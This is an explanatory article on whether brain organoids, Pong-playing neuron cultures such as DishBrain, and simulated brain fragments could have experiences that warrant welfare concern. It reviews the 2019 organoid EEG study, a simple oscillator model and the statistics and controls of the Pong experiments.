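# Brain organoids and neuron cultures that play Pong as guides to the welfare of simulated brain fragments

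## Brain tissue in dishes, simulated fragments and the question of feedback

Neural organoids are small three-dimensional tissues, grown from stem cells, that reproduce some features of a developing brain region. Laboratories use them and flat cultures of neurons to study development, disease and, more recently, learning. Some organoids produce electrical rhythms resembling those of a preterm infant's brain, and one team trained flat cultures to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. Both results led to debate about whether tissue in a dish could be conscious or suffer.

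The same arguments apply to computer simulations of pieces of brain, which have grown quickly in size. Much of the dispute over both tissue and software is about connecting the neurons to a world so that they have sensory input, motor output and a goal. In *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, the neuroscientist Kosik (2024) thinks present organoids fall far short of consciousness, but expects the possibility to deserve more serious attention once they have robotic attachments and more brain-like circuits.

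### Tissue in a dish

Laboratories make organoids by turning a donor's skin or blood cells back into stem cells and steering those towards becoming neural cells, which then largely organise themselves. Some organoids develop with little guidance and contain a mixture of brain regions. A cortical organoid models only the cerebral cortex, the outer sheet of the brain. An assembloid consists of organoids modelling different regions, which researchers have fused so that they connect to one another. Most organoids lack blood vessels and microglia (the brain's immune cells), and Kosik notes that the centre often contains no living tissue.

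Published sizes vary widely. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, put the typical count at tens of millions of neurons, against 86 billion in an adult human brain, and say the largest organoids are about the size of a little fingernail. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (2023), a programme for using organoids as computers, describes a standardised type less than half a millimetre across, with fewer than 100,000 cells. The difference in width could explain most of the gap between these counts. A ball of tissue four millimetres wide has about 500 times the volume of one half a millimetre wide, so at the same density it would hold roughly 50 million cells if the smaller one held 100,000.

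A flat neuron culture is a thin layer of neurons spread over a surface. It lacks an organoid's depth and layering, but electrodes can reach its cells easily. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a Pong system that used such cultures, some from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Each culture held about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, an ethics paper on the experiment.

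The cells grow on a multielectrode array, a chip that records from neurons and stimulates them electrically. Experimenters decide what the pulses represent. For example, they might use some electrodes to encode the position of a ball and treat firing near others as a command to move a paddle. The pulses are not inherently visual, and they are the only input the neurons receive from the game.

### Pieces of brain in a computer

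A simulated fragment is a computer simulation of part of a nervous system, such as a patch of cortex, run without the rest of the brain. For each model neuron, the software stores a few numbers, including the voltage across the cell's membrane, and updates them in small time steps. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, and after a delay the signal changes the voltage of connected neurons. Simple models treat each neuron as a point, while detailed ones divide its branches into compartments and compute the currents in each.

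Much of the interest in fragments comes from people who hope to copy whole brains. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) proposed scanning a brain in fine detail and building software that behaves in essentially the same way. They called a model an "emulation" only if it reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, and a "simulation" if it only matches the results. Their roadmap places "partial brain emulations", of a retina or a small circuit in the visual cortex, before the emulation of any whole animal.

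Researchers simulate fragments partly because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy of a brain needs. With a small circuit, they can run versions at several levels of detail and compare each with the real thing. The early visual system suits this well because each stage supplies the next with fairly well-defined input. Detailed wiring data for mouse and human brains also cover only small pieces. The largest densely mapped volume of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). In the comparable human sample, researchers have fully checked the wiring of 104 cells out of some 16,000.

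Some fragments are now very large. In November 2025 the Allen Institute announced a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, with 26 billion synapses (the connections between neurons), in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. The team showed it running in a resting state. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, with 100 trillion synapses. No map of a human brain's actual synapses exists, so their program generates the individual connections by rule from brain-imaging data. The table below compares these systems with three animals, whose neuron counts come from the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

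| System | Neurons | Share of a human brain's count |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | 1 in 290 million |
| Simulated patch of mouse visual cortex (Zanichelli and colleagues) | about 52,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Small standardised organoid | under 100,000 cells | less than 1 in 860,000 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 1 in 610,000 |
| DishBrain culture | about 1 million cells | 1 in 86,000 |
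| Simulated mouse cortex (Allen Institute) | almost 10 million | 1 in 9,000 |
| Large organoid | tens of millions | 1 in several thousand |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 in 1,200 |
| CerebroSim (Feng and colleagues) | 86 billion | equal |

Neuron count is a poor guide to mental life. A fruit fly finds food and courts mates, though its brain has only a small fraction as many cells as a large organoid.

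### Open and closed loops

In an open loop, a neural system's activity has no effect on the input it receives next. A simulated patch of visual cortex shown a recorded film is in an open loop, because the film plays the same way whatever the neurons do. In a closed loop, activity changes the next input. DishBrain's neurons moved the paddle, and whether it hit the ball determined the next pulses they received.

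Simulated worms have been built both with and without feedback. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), earlier models in the OpenWorm project, which simulates *C. elegans*, were largely open-loop. In the later BAAIWorm, motor neurons drive the muscles of a simulated body, and the body's movements change what the sensory neurons receive. The model includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, however. *The embodied brain* (2026) distinguishes two loops that a simulated body can close. One runs through the body, as when a limb's position feeds back to the circuit that moved it, and the other runs through the surroundings, as when turning changes the view.

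Feedback in this sense always passes through something outside the neural system. Neurons in an isolated organoid still excite one another in circles, and an open loop leaves that internal activity intact. Kagan and colleagues use "embodiment" broadly, for any arrangement that gives a culture feedback on the effects of its activity, so the body in their case is a game paddle. A loop does not supply a goal, so experimenters have to add one by making some outcomes bring a different kind of stimulation from others.

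### Experience, feeling and precaution

Consciousness means having experiences of any kind, so that there is something it is like to be the system. A person who stares at a grey wall and has no feelings about it is still conscious of grey. Kosik complains that a recent consensus glossary merely swaps the word "consciousness" for "experience". The definition is indeed close to circular, but it separates consciousness from intelligence and wakefulness.

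Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as a toothache. Valence is that pleasant or unpleasant quality, which changes when a warm bath becomes scalding. Kagan and colleagues use "sentience" in a weaker sense, for being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, so a culture could meet their definition without feeling anything.

Welfare concern is a reason to take precautions for a system's own sake, and it can apply even when it is uncertain whether the system is sentient. Sandberg, quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, argues that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, the same cruel impulse is present in pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. The rule behind this example, quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, is to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat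 it accordingly.

That rule works for a whole mouse but is hard to apply to a fragment. A simulated patch of visual cortex copies a real patch, and it is unclear what mental properties a real patch has. The patch contributed to the animal's seeing, but perhaps only the whole animal ever saw anything. Wood and colleagues report that sceptics about organoids make the same point when they invoke the mereological fallacy, the mistake of attributing to a part what belongs to the whole.

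Brain tissue in a dish and simulated brain fragments are worth comparing because both are parts of brains, or resemble them, with no animal around them, and the living tissue is available for experiment. Neither can report anything. Henry Greely, a Stanford bioethicist, raised this problem for brain "surrogates" in general. As Discover summarises his worry, it is unclear how anyone would recognise suffering in one. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) say in *Consciousness science* that a test for consciousness applicable to organoids and AI would be a key development. They also cite a review listing more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, so agreement on such a test is probably not close.

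Four groups of views bear most directly on fragments:

- **Global workspace theory.** Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many regions to use it at once. In humans the main hubs lie in the frontal and parietal lobes.
- **Integrated information theory.** Its proponents start from what they take to be essential features of experience and derive a quantity, Φ, for how much information a system generates as a unified whole. On some readings a very small system could have a little consciousness.
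- **Sensorimotor and enactive views.** Perceiving is something an organism does. It moves, its input changes in step with the movement, and experience depends on that exchange.
- **Views that tie consciousness to living tissue.** These make metabolism or the upkeep of a living body essential, which leaves organoids as candidates and excludes every simulation. A conscious emulation requires the opposite assumption, which Sandberg and Bostrom call multiple realizability: different physical materials can produce the same mental state.

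### What feedback might contribute

Feedback from a world could be part of experience, help build the structure that experience needs, or merely give observers evidence of experience. More than one of these could be true, but they have different consequences for welfare. The sceptics' argument from isolation, as Wood and colleagues summarise it, mixes the claim that a disembodied organoid lacks something essential with the claim that it cannot grow the right networks.

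If feedback is an ingredient of experience, then experience partly consists in acting on a world and sensing the result. Kosik writes that for proponents of embodied cognition the organoid's lack of a body is a "fatal flaw", however good its anatomy becomes. Closing the feedback loop could then be the very step at which experience begins. Dreams are a difficulty for this view, since a sleeper barely moves and senses little but still has vivid experiences. Wood and colleagues cite dreaming in this connection, along with phantom limb pain, in which people feel a limb they have lost. A defender can answer that the dreamer has had a body for years, whereas an organoid, as Kosik points out, does not even have the memory of one. That is a fair answer, but it makes experience depend on the feedback a system had in the past rather than the feedback it has now.

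Simulation allows a sharper test. In a replay run, researchers record the inputs from a closed-loop run and feed them back in, so the outputs no longer affect anything. If the software starts from the same state and draws the same random numbers, every model neuron fires exactly as it did the first time. Anyone who thinks experience requires a live feedback loop must therefore accept that the first run could contain an experience and the second none, even though the neurons fired identically. An enactivist may accept that, but it is incompatible with the view that experience depends only on what happens inside the system.

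Feedback may matter because it shapes how neural tissue is wired. Kagan and colleagues point to work in mice in which disrupting the link between movement and vision affected the visual cortex. But Wood and colleagues argue that networks of the relevant kind already begin to form in organoids with no sensory input, and Kosik, who disagrees with them about the likelihood of consciousness, describes structured firing that appears before any experience. These findings show that some organisation arises without input from the outside world, but not that enough arises for consciousness. Wood and colleagues concede that the markers of different brain regions in today's organoids are scattered and lack the layering of a real brain.

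Feedback's role in building neural structure also separates organoids from simulated fragments. An organoid that has never been in a closed loop has only the structure that growth provides. A fragment copied from an adult animal's cortex would inherit wiring shaped by years of seeing and moving, even if the copy itself never received any input. If the structure is what counts, welfare concern for such a copy could be due as soon as it runs, even before it is connected to a game or a body.

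The remaining possibility is that feedback only helps people find out what is already there. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend giving a model a simulated or robotic body because any difference between its behaviour and the animal's exposes gaps in the model. Similarly, a patient who squeezes a doctor's hand on request gives evidence of being conscious but does not become conscious by squeezing. By the same reasoning, disconnecting a culture from its game would remove the observers' evidence without making the culture any less likely to have experiences. That evidence may be weak in any case. Kosik allows that learning a task might provide content for a conscious experience but denies that learning guarantees one, and success at Pong is even weaker evidence about whether any of the signals feel bad.

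## Cortical organoids whose activity resembles a preterm infant's EEG

In August 2019 a team at the University of California, San Diego, reported that cortical organoids produced bursts of activity like those in the EEGs of babies born early. Some headlines claimed more than the team had measured. An EEG, or electroencephalogram, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The organoids had no senses and controlled nothing, so any organisation in their activity developed without input from the outside world.

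### Ten months of recordings

In *Complex Oscillatory Waves Emerging from Cortical Organoids Model Early Human Brain Network*, Trujillo, Gao and colleagues (2019) grew cortical organoids from human stem cells. They let about four million loose cells clump into spheres in a rotating dish, then added growth factors in sequence over several weeks to steer the spheres towards becoming cortex. After one month, more than 70% of the cells were progenitors, which divide and later produce neurons. By three to six months, most were support cells or excitatory neurons, whose signals make other neurons more likely to fire. Inhibitory neurons, which have the opposite effect, appeared mainly between six and ten months and eventually made up about 15% of the neurons.

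At six weeks the team moved organoids onto multielectrode arrays with 64 electrodes per well, and from the eighth week it recorded four minutes of activity each week. The arrays picked up spikes from nearby neurons and the local field potential, a slower voltage produced by the combined currents of many cells. The electrodes were 0.2 millimetres apart, too far to separate one neuron from another, so the results describe populations of cells. Jürgen Knoblich, an organoid researcher outside the team, pointed out in Scientific American's *Lab-Grown “Mini Brains” Can Now Mimic the Neural Activity* that the recordings were also only two-dimensional.

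Firing rates rose over the ten months and stayed above those of flat cultures. Buschman's press release for the university, *Machine Learning Algorithm Can’t Distinguish These Lab Mini-Brains from Preemie Babies*, credits the new growing method with an increase from 3,000 to 300,000 spikes a minute.

Most of this firing came in "network events", short bursts separated by long silences, in which nearly all the active electrodes picked up spikes at once. At two months, an event occurred about every 20 seconds and consisted of a single surge. From four months, a second peak followed the first after 300 to 500 milliseconds. By six months, each event contained several peaks, which recurred two or three times per second.

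The timing of the events then became less regular. Trujillo and colleagues measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between events by the average gap. This ratio rose from close to 0 at two months, as for a ticking clock, to close to 1 at ten months, as for events that occur at random moments. They interpret the change as growing complexity, but also mention more mundane explanations, such as small initial differences between organoids or differences in how each one sat on the electrodes.

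The team used drugs on six-month-old organoids to find out what produced the events. Blocking the receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, stopped the events, as did drugs that mimic GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter. Blocking GABA with bicuculline made events more frequent and left their first peak as strong as before, but eliminated the later peaks. Excitation therefore starts an event, and inhibition is necessary for the rhythm inside it.

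Neurospheres, simpler clusters of neurons grown from the same kind of stem cell, lacked the rhythm. Organoids with a mutation in MECP2, the gene behind Rett syndrome, did not develop synchronised firing, according to The Transmitter's *Brain organoids show realistic neuronal firing rhythms* (2018).

### Estimating an organoid's age from infant EEG

The EEG of a very premature baby alternates between near silence and bursts lasting a few seconds. The silences shorten as the baby approaches term, and later the activity becomes continuous. Trujillo and colleagues wanted to know whether organoid activity changed with age in a similar way.

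The team used a public dataset of 567 recordings from 39 infants, made between 24 and 38 weeks after the mother's last period. For privacy reasons, it contained no raw EEG, only 23 summary features of each recording. They kept 12 that they could sensibly calculate for an organoid. Nine described the timing of bursts, such as the number per hour, their length and the gaps between them. The other three gave the share of the signal's power in different frequency bands. They dropped measures of signal strength, which the skull affects, and of coordination between the brain's two hemispheres, which an organoid doesn't have.

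Next they fitted a linear model that estimates an infant's age by multiplying each of these features by a weight and adding the results. For example, each extra burst per hour raised the estimate by 0.058 weeks, so 17 extra bursts per hour added about a week. They penalized large weights to make the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. They tested the model on infants whose data had not been used to fit it, then applied it with the same weights to the features of eight organoid cultures.

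The model's age estimates were poor and widely scattered for organoids younger than 25 weeks, which is not very surprising, because its training data included almost no infants that young. After 25 weeks, the average estimate rose roughly in step with the organoids' real age. The estimates showed no such trend for mouse neurons, flat cultures of human neurons or cultured cells from human fetal brains.

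Some features matched much more closely than others between organoids and infants. The number of bursts per hour was similar and rose with age in both. The longest gaps between bursts also matched well. The typical length of a burst differed in value and changed differently with age, and several other features changed inconsistently with age.

The match is good evidence that parts of the tissue's electrical development follow a timetable that doesn't depend on a body or sensory input. It is much weaker evidence that an organoid resembles an infant's brain in other ways. A formula for estimating children's ages from their heights would also give plausible ages for a sapling that grew six centimetres a year. The failed controls show that the trend is not common to all neurons in dishes, but they cannot show that tissue with this trend shares other features with an infant's brain. The press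 release's headline is wrong because the algorithm was used to estimate ages, not to distinguish organoids from babies.

Even if an organoid's activity perfectly matched a preterm infant's EEG, that would not settle whether the organoid has experiences. Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* reports that some researchers do not consider a preterm infant's brain activity complex enough to count as conscious. The rhythm itself is also weak evidence of experience. Discover's *Brainwaves in Organoids?* notes that its closest adult equivalent is the delta wave of deep sleep and unconsciousness. Slow waves also persist in cortex that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the brain.

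### A rhythm from two equations

Gao told The New York Times (2019) that such patterns probably do not need a brain's billions of neurons, only some critical mass. In a simulation the requirement is far lower. Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan published a model in 1972 that represents a patch of cortex by just two quantities: the fraction of its excitatory cells that are active, *E*, and the fraction of its inhibitory cells that are active, *I*. With one convenient choice of numbers, a simple version of the equations is:

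$$\tau\frac{dE}{dt} = -E + S(12E - 12I)$$

$$\tau\frac{dI}{dt} = -I + S(12E - 6)$$

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function *S* converts the total input to a population into a level of activity between 0 and 1, and the constant τ sets how quickly each population responds. Excitatory cells excite one another and the inhibitory cells. The inhibitory cells suppress the excitatory ones, but the −6 keeps the inhibitory cells quiet until excitation is fairly strong. The equations include no external input that changes over time.

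There is one balance point, at *E* = *I* = ½. Both inputs are then zero, and *S*(0) = ½, so neither population changes. To see whether the balance is stable, suppose that *E* and *I* differ from ½ by small amounts *e* and *i*. The slope of *S* at zero is ¼, so each weight of 12 acts like a 3:

$$\tau\frac{de}{dt} = 2e - 3i, \qquad \tau\frac{di}{dt} = 3e - i$$

The eigenvalues of this pair are about 0.5 ± 2.6√−1, in units of 1/τ. The positive real part means that any small disturbance grows, and the imaginary part means that it circles the balance point as it grows. Neither population's activity can go below 0 or above 1, and there is no other balance point to settle at, so the two populations eventually repeat the same cycle forever. In each cycle, excitation builds on itself and recruits inhibition, which suppresses it. Inhibition then fades because there is less excitation to drive it,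 and excitation recovers.

Solving the equations numerically gives a cycle lasting about 3.7τ, with *E* swinging between roughly 0.24 and 0.76. The cycle repeats 2.7 times per second if τ is 100 milliseconds, which is within the range of the organoids' rhythm, and 27 times per second if τ is 10 milliseconds.

Deleting the term −12*I* crudely imitates giving bicuculline. *E* climbs almost to 1 and stays there, so the rhythm disappears. The model then has nothing to end a burst, whereas the organoids' events still died away. The model can also imitate development. If the excitatory cells' weight on one another starts low and gradually increases, with a constant input adjusted to keep the balance point at ½, activity stays steady until the weight passes 8 and then begins to oscillate.

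Two numbers in a spreadsheet can produce a rhythm, and hardly anyone would worry about their welfare. A rhythm in a simulated fragment is therefore very weak evidence of experience, because it would be expected whether or not the fragment had any. An organoid's rhythm is at least informative about the tissue, because nobody set its frequency and the MECP2 organoids show that it can fail to appear when development goes wrong. Modellers often adjust a simulation until its activity matches recordings, in which case a lifelike rhythm mostly shows that the adjustment worked. If the rhythm arose without tuning from wiring copied from a real brain, it would be a reason to trust the copy, and any case for welfare concern would then rest on what the copied circuit does.

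### The argument over consciousness

Alysson Muotri, who led the 2019 study with Bradley Voytek, told The New York Times that some colleagues thought organoids would never be conscious. "Now I'm not so sure," he said. In the same article, Christof Koch, then president of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, warned that the more organoids resembled brains, the more likely they would be to feel pain and distress. But Koch told Scientific American that the existing ones almost certainly felt nothing, because they lacked neurons for sensing pain and the circuitry for processing it.

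Koch's reason is good as far as pain goes, but it does not rule out painless experience. Researchers could also remove the obstacle by adding the missing cells, a possibility Muotri himself raised. Muotri later said that he might need a conscious organoid to study conditions such as autism properly. This did not alarm him, because laboratories already experiment on conscious animals, but he said he would welcome stricter guidelines, which could include limits on pain.

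Kosik reviews the main theories of consciousness and argues that organoids meet no working definition of it. Higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious when the brain also represents that state, require large areas of cortex to work together, as does global workspace theory. In predictive processing theories, the brain compares its expectations with incoming signals and corrects the errors. This requires pathways running in both directions between levels of the cortex, and an organoid's layers are too poorly defined to provide them. Kosik considers integrated information theory a possible but dubious exception.

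He also doubts that an organoid has a developmental age in any simple sense. Particular genes control when each step of brain development happens, and he thinks this makes it very hard to match a small piece of tissue to a stage of the whole brain. This is a fair warning about the 2019 age estimates, because a single number in weeks seems to describe the organoid's general maturity, but the model used only the timing of its bursts and a few frequency bands.

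Wood and colleagues reply that confidently denying organoid consciousness is premature. Heart organoids begin to beat on their own once they are mature enough, and brain organoids run the same genetic programme that produces conscious brains in the womb. They therefore put the burden of proof on sceptics to explain why consciousness alone would fail to appear as the tissue matures. They also see a tension in praising organoids as faithful models of brain development while dismissing the idea that they could develop consciousness, one of the main results of that process.

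The comparison with the heart is weaker than it looks, because anyone can see a heart organoid beat but nobody knows how to observe consciousness in a dish. We therefore have no record of whether brain organoids become conscious. An organoid can also model some features well and others poorly. Wood and colleagues accept part of this when they say that organoids with mature networks might still be "empty houses" with no experience inside.

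Wood and colleagues also restrict their argument to assembloids and organoids that contain several brain regions, because organoids that model a single region may lack the connections that theories of consciousness require. The 2019 organoids were cortical, so the best-known evidence in the debate appears to fall outside their argument. Kosik has the better argument about those organoids. The main disagreement between the two papers is about the next few years, and Wood and colleagues are right that a field without an agreed theory of consciousness cannot be very sure about them.

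Part of the dispute is about what consciousness is, rather than the state of the tissue. Undark (2025), which interviewed one of the researchers who drew the distinction, describes two views. If consciousness consists in patterns of brain activity, an organoid with the right patterns would be conscious. If it belongs to the whole person or animal, as the mereological objection assumes, neither an organoid nor a simulated fragment could ever have it. Even on the first view, matching how often bursts occur is far from matching the patterns themselves.

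### Firing sequences and organoids that live for years

Tjitse van der Molen and colleagues (2025) strengthened the evidence that organoids organise themselves without experience. They looked at the order in which neurons fire during a burst. In human and mouse organoids, some neurons fired in a nearly fixed sequence while others were more flexible. Slices of cortex from newborn mice showed the same balance, but cultures grown from separated cortical cells did not. The researchers concluded that the sequences come from an architecture that development lays down independently of experience.

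This resemblance is more detailed than the one from 2019 because it concerns the order in which neurons fire within a burst, not just how often bursts happen. UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025) presents the patterns as instructions for understanding the world. That description is generous, because a firing sequence in an organoid that has never received a signal from outside does not yet represent anything in the world, though such a sequence might later help a brain represent what it sees.

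Organoids have also reached later stages of development. Wood and colleagues judged from gene activity that the most mature organoids at the time were at the level of a 24-week fetus. Faravelli, Antón-Bolaños and colleagues (2026), in *Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years*, kept cortical organoids alive for more than five years. Harvard, where the team works, says this is three times the previous record and that each organoid contains more than a million cells. The organoids' gene activity and the chemical marks on their DNA came to resemble those of brains after birth. Methods developed on human cortex to estimate age from such marks gave reliable ages for the organoids.

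The cells also seemed to retain a record of how far they had developed. The team mixed progenitors from nine-month-old and 15-day-old organoids. The older cells skipped the early steps and within two weeks produced cell types that normally appear at about two months, according to The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule*.

However, the neurons began losing neuronal signals at around one year and continued to decline, so an organoid could look postnatal by its gene activity while its neurons were failing. This supports Kosik's doubts about giving organoids a single age. Muotri, who was not involved, added that gene activity is an imperfect guide to the proteins a cell makes. A second set of organoids grew in a medium with less glucose and a more natural balance of salts. At one year they had more neurons and stronger network activity than organoids in the standard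 medium, and at two years they were still firing in bursts.

Wood and colleagues had attached some importance to the period just after 24 weeks, because fetuses then form the connections between thalamus and cortex that some researchers think conscious pain requires. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, relays most sensory signals to the cortex. A cortical organoid has no thalamus, so even when its gene activity matches that of a fetus past this age, it lacks the connections on which the argument about pain depends.

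Paola Arlotta, who led the Harvard work, told Scientific American in *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains* that even faint consciousness in organoids is considered "highly, highly, highly unlikely". She expects their maturation to stall without blood vessels, large-scale structure and sensory input from a body. Her team has started to test the effect of sensory input. In The New York Times (2025), she described giving organoids cells like those of the retina so that they can respond to light. She suspects the stimulation will make them more complex and help them live longer. The organoids would still be unable to change the input they receive.

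## DishBrain and the neurons that learned to play Pong

Unlike those organoids, the flat cultures in DishBrain could affect their own input by moving the paddle. In 2022 Kagan and colleagues reported that these cultures played Pong better after five minutes than at the start. The improvement was small. Much of the argument that followed was about the word "sentience" in the paper's title.

### Closed loops before DishBrain

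In 2001 Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom trained cultures of rat cortical neurons by stopping a stimulus when the neurons gave the desired response. They sent pulses to one part of a culture until a chosen group of neurons elsewhere in it fired within 50 milliseconds of a pulse. The response was rare at first, but after several cycles it came quickly and reliably, according to *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, a later paper on simulated networks.

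The result was hard to repeat. Nine years later, le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010) used the same procedure in *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*. They found an improvement on average, though the procedure did not seem to work in some experiments. The training always altered the pattern of connections more than random stimulation or no stimulation did.

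Steve Potter's group gave cultures something closer to a body by connecting them to "animats", or simulated animals, and "hybrots", or robots controlled by a culture. Software turned patterns of firing into movement and sensor readings into pulses. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* also describes a culture that learned to keep a simulated aircraft steady in pitch and roll.

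Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008) point out in *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* that cultures had already controlled animats and a mobile robot with no defined goal. Other animats avoided obstacles or followed objects, but they used fixed rules and did not learn. If a closed loop alone were enough for welfare concern, these systems would have warranted it years before anyone taught neurons to play Pong.

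### From ball to pulses and from firing to paddle

The mouse cultures had about 800,000 cells on each chip, slightly fewer than the human ones. The mouse cells fired in synchronised bursts within two weeks, while most of the human cells took more than ten weeks. For some later tests, the team used a quicker method that put only 100,000 human neurons and 25,000 support cells on a chip.

The chip had some 26,000 electrodes on eight square millimetres. It could record from 1,024 of them at once, but only eight delivered pulses. Those eight lay in a "sensory" area, and the team labelled other patches "motor" regions. The neurons had settled on the chip at random, so the labels describe only how the software used each area.

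The choice of electrode indicated how high or low the ball was. The pulse rate indicated its distance, rising linearly from four per second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's side. As Scientific American explains, the researchers converted the signals and responses into a visual display, and the same pulses could have represented a tray that someone was trying to keep level.

Every ten milliseconds, the software counted the spikes in the motor regions and moved the paddle up if the "up" regions were more active or down if the "down" regions were. Many cultures fired more on one side of the chip, which would have sent the paddle straight to an edge, so the software also scaled each region's activity against a target rate. It did nothing else to interpret the firing and did not adapt during play, so any learning had to happen in the cells. However, the layout of the motor regions came from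 a pilot study in which an algorithm tried several arrangements and favoured those with longer rallies.

Recording electrodes pick up stimulation pulses as well as neural spikes. A program that counted those pulses as spikes could move the paddle in step with the ball without any neurons. Controls in an early pilot study seemed to perform better than they should have, and the team suspected this error was the cause. The team eventually made the software ignore all motor activity whenever it sent a pulse.

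### The signals after a hit and after a miss

When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 hertz for a tenth of a second, at the same 75 millivolts as the ball signals, and play continued. When the paddle missed, the electrodes delivered pulses at random places and times for four seconds, at 150 millivolts and five hertz. All stimulation then stopped for another four seconds before a new ball set off in a random direction.

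Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues report in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) that cultures averaged 69 rallies in a 20-minute session. At eight seconds per miss, a typical culture spent about nine of those minutes in the periods after misses, and received random pulses for half of that time. Evidence that such a signal changes behaviour would not settle whether it could be unpleasant.

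Kagan and colleagues call the hit signal predictable and the miss signal unpredictable, but the two also differed in other ways. The miss signal interrupted the game, lasted 40 times as long, and had twice the voltage, which the team expected to make cells fire regardless of their state. A cleaner test would have compared the random pulses with a fixed pattern of equal length and voltage. Without that comparison, the experiment can show that the consequences of a miss matter, but not that their unpredictability is the reason.

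### How much the cultures improved

The team compared the first five minutes of each session with the remaining 15. Its main measure was average rally length, the number of hits before a miss. It also counted "aces", in which the paddle missed the opening ball, and long rallies of more than three hits.

Both mouse and human cultures improved on all three measures. The paper's main text gives *t* values for these changes. Dividing each *t* value by the square root of the number of sessions gives a standardised effect size, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

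| Change from the first 5 to the last 15 minutes | Mouse cultures (101 sessions) | Human cultures (138 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer rallies | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Fewer aces | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| More long rallies | 0.55 | 0.88 |

These effect sizes range from small to large by the usual conventions, but they measure how consistent the change was, and a culture can improve consistently while still playing badly. The human cultures also began worse than chips without cells, so part of their gain was recovery from a poor start. By the later period, both kinds of culture had longer rallies than every control group.

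The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. For rally length in human cultures, Kagan and colleagues report about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is what a *t*-test gives if all 138 sessions count as independent. But the sessions came from only 11 cultures, and sessions with the same culture are likely to be similar. In the extreme case where every session with a culture gave the same result, there would be only 11 independent observations, and the p-value would be about 0.015. For the nine mouse cultures, it would be about 0.1. The correct p-values are probably between these and the reported ones, so the human result looks fairly secure and the mouse result less so.

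Several controls showed no improvement, including chips that held only nutrient medium, human kidney cells, a paddle that software moved at random, and resting cultures, whose firing moved the paddle although they received no pulses. Medium and kidney cells are electrically quiet, so they help rule out equipment faults, but they don't show whether a simpler active material would also improve. A later experiment with a hydrogel suggests that one might.

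The team also checked whether the cultures had merely moved the paddle more. The randomly driven paddle moved the most but played no better than the other controls. Cultures with fewer aces tended to have more long rallies, which would be unlikely if they had just kept the paddle in one corner.

### What happened when the team changed the feedback

In another 486 sessions, the team varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures received the standard signals. In a "silent" condition, all stimulation stopped after a miss for as long as the random pulses would have lasted, then a new ball started in a random direction. These cultures received no special signal after a hit. In a "no-feedback" condition, a missed ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and the game continued, while pulses still indicated the ball's position.

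Only cultures with the standard signals improved significantly over the session. The silent cultures did worse than those cultures in the last 15 minutes but better than the no-feedback cultures. *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation* (Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues, 2023) gives average scores for the same conditions from 41 cultures. The last column of the table below converts their hits per miss into an approximate percentage.

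| Condition | After a miss | Hits per miss | Balls returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | No pulses at any time | 0.75 | 43% |
| No feedback | Ball bounces and play continues | 0.79 | 44% |
| Silent | Pulses stop, then a new ball | 0.87 | 46% |
| Standard | Random pulses, then a new ball | 0.90 | 47% |

"Learned to play Pong" is therefore a generous description. With the standard signals, cultures missed the ball more often than they hit it, and they returned about four more balls in every hundred than cultures that received no information about the game. The difference between the standard and silent conditions is smaller than its standard error, so the random pulses had little detectable effect in these sessions.

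The silent condition is hard to explain with the idea behind Shahaf and Marom's training, that neurons keep doing whatever makes stimulation stop. If that were right, a culture that gets silence after each miss should learn to miss. Kagan and colleagues have a better explanation, that a miss still brought uncertainty because the next ball's direction was unpredictable.

The DishBrain paper describes the no-feedback condition as an open loop and concludes that neurons need a closed loop to learn. However, its methods section says that the pulses encoded the ball's position relative to the paddle. If that was true in every condition, moving the paddle still changed the next pulses, so the loop remained closed. This is uncertain, because the paper's account of an early pilot mentions only the ball's height. If the loop did remain closed, the no-feedback condition removed the goal but not the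 loop, and the lack of improvement would suggest that neurons need consequences as well as a closed loop to learn.

Kagan and colleagues note that their study lacked a control in which stimulation did not depend on what the culture did. An experimenter could record all the pulses one culture receives during a game and deliver them to a second culture. The second culture would receive equally varied input, including random bursts, but its activity could not change that input. This would resemble a replay run in a simulation, although the tissue would not repeat the earlier firing exactly.

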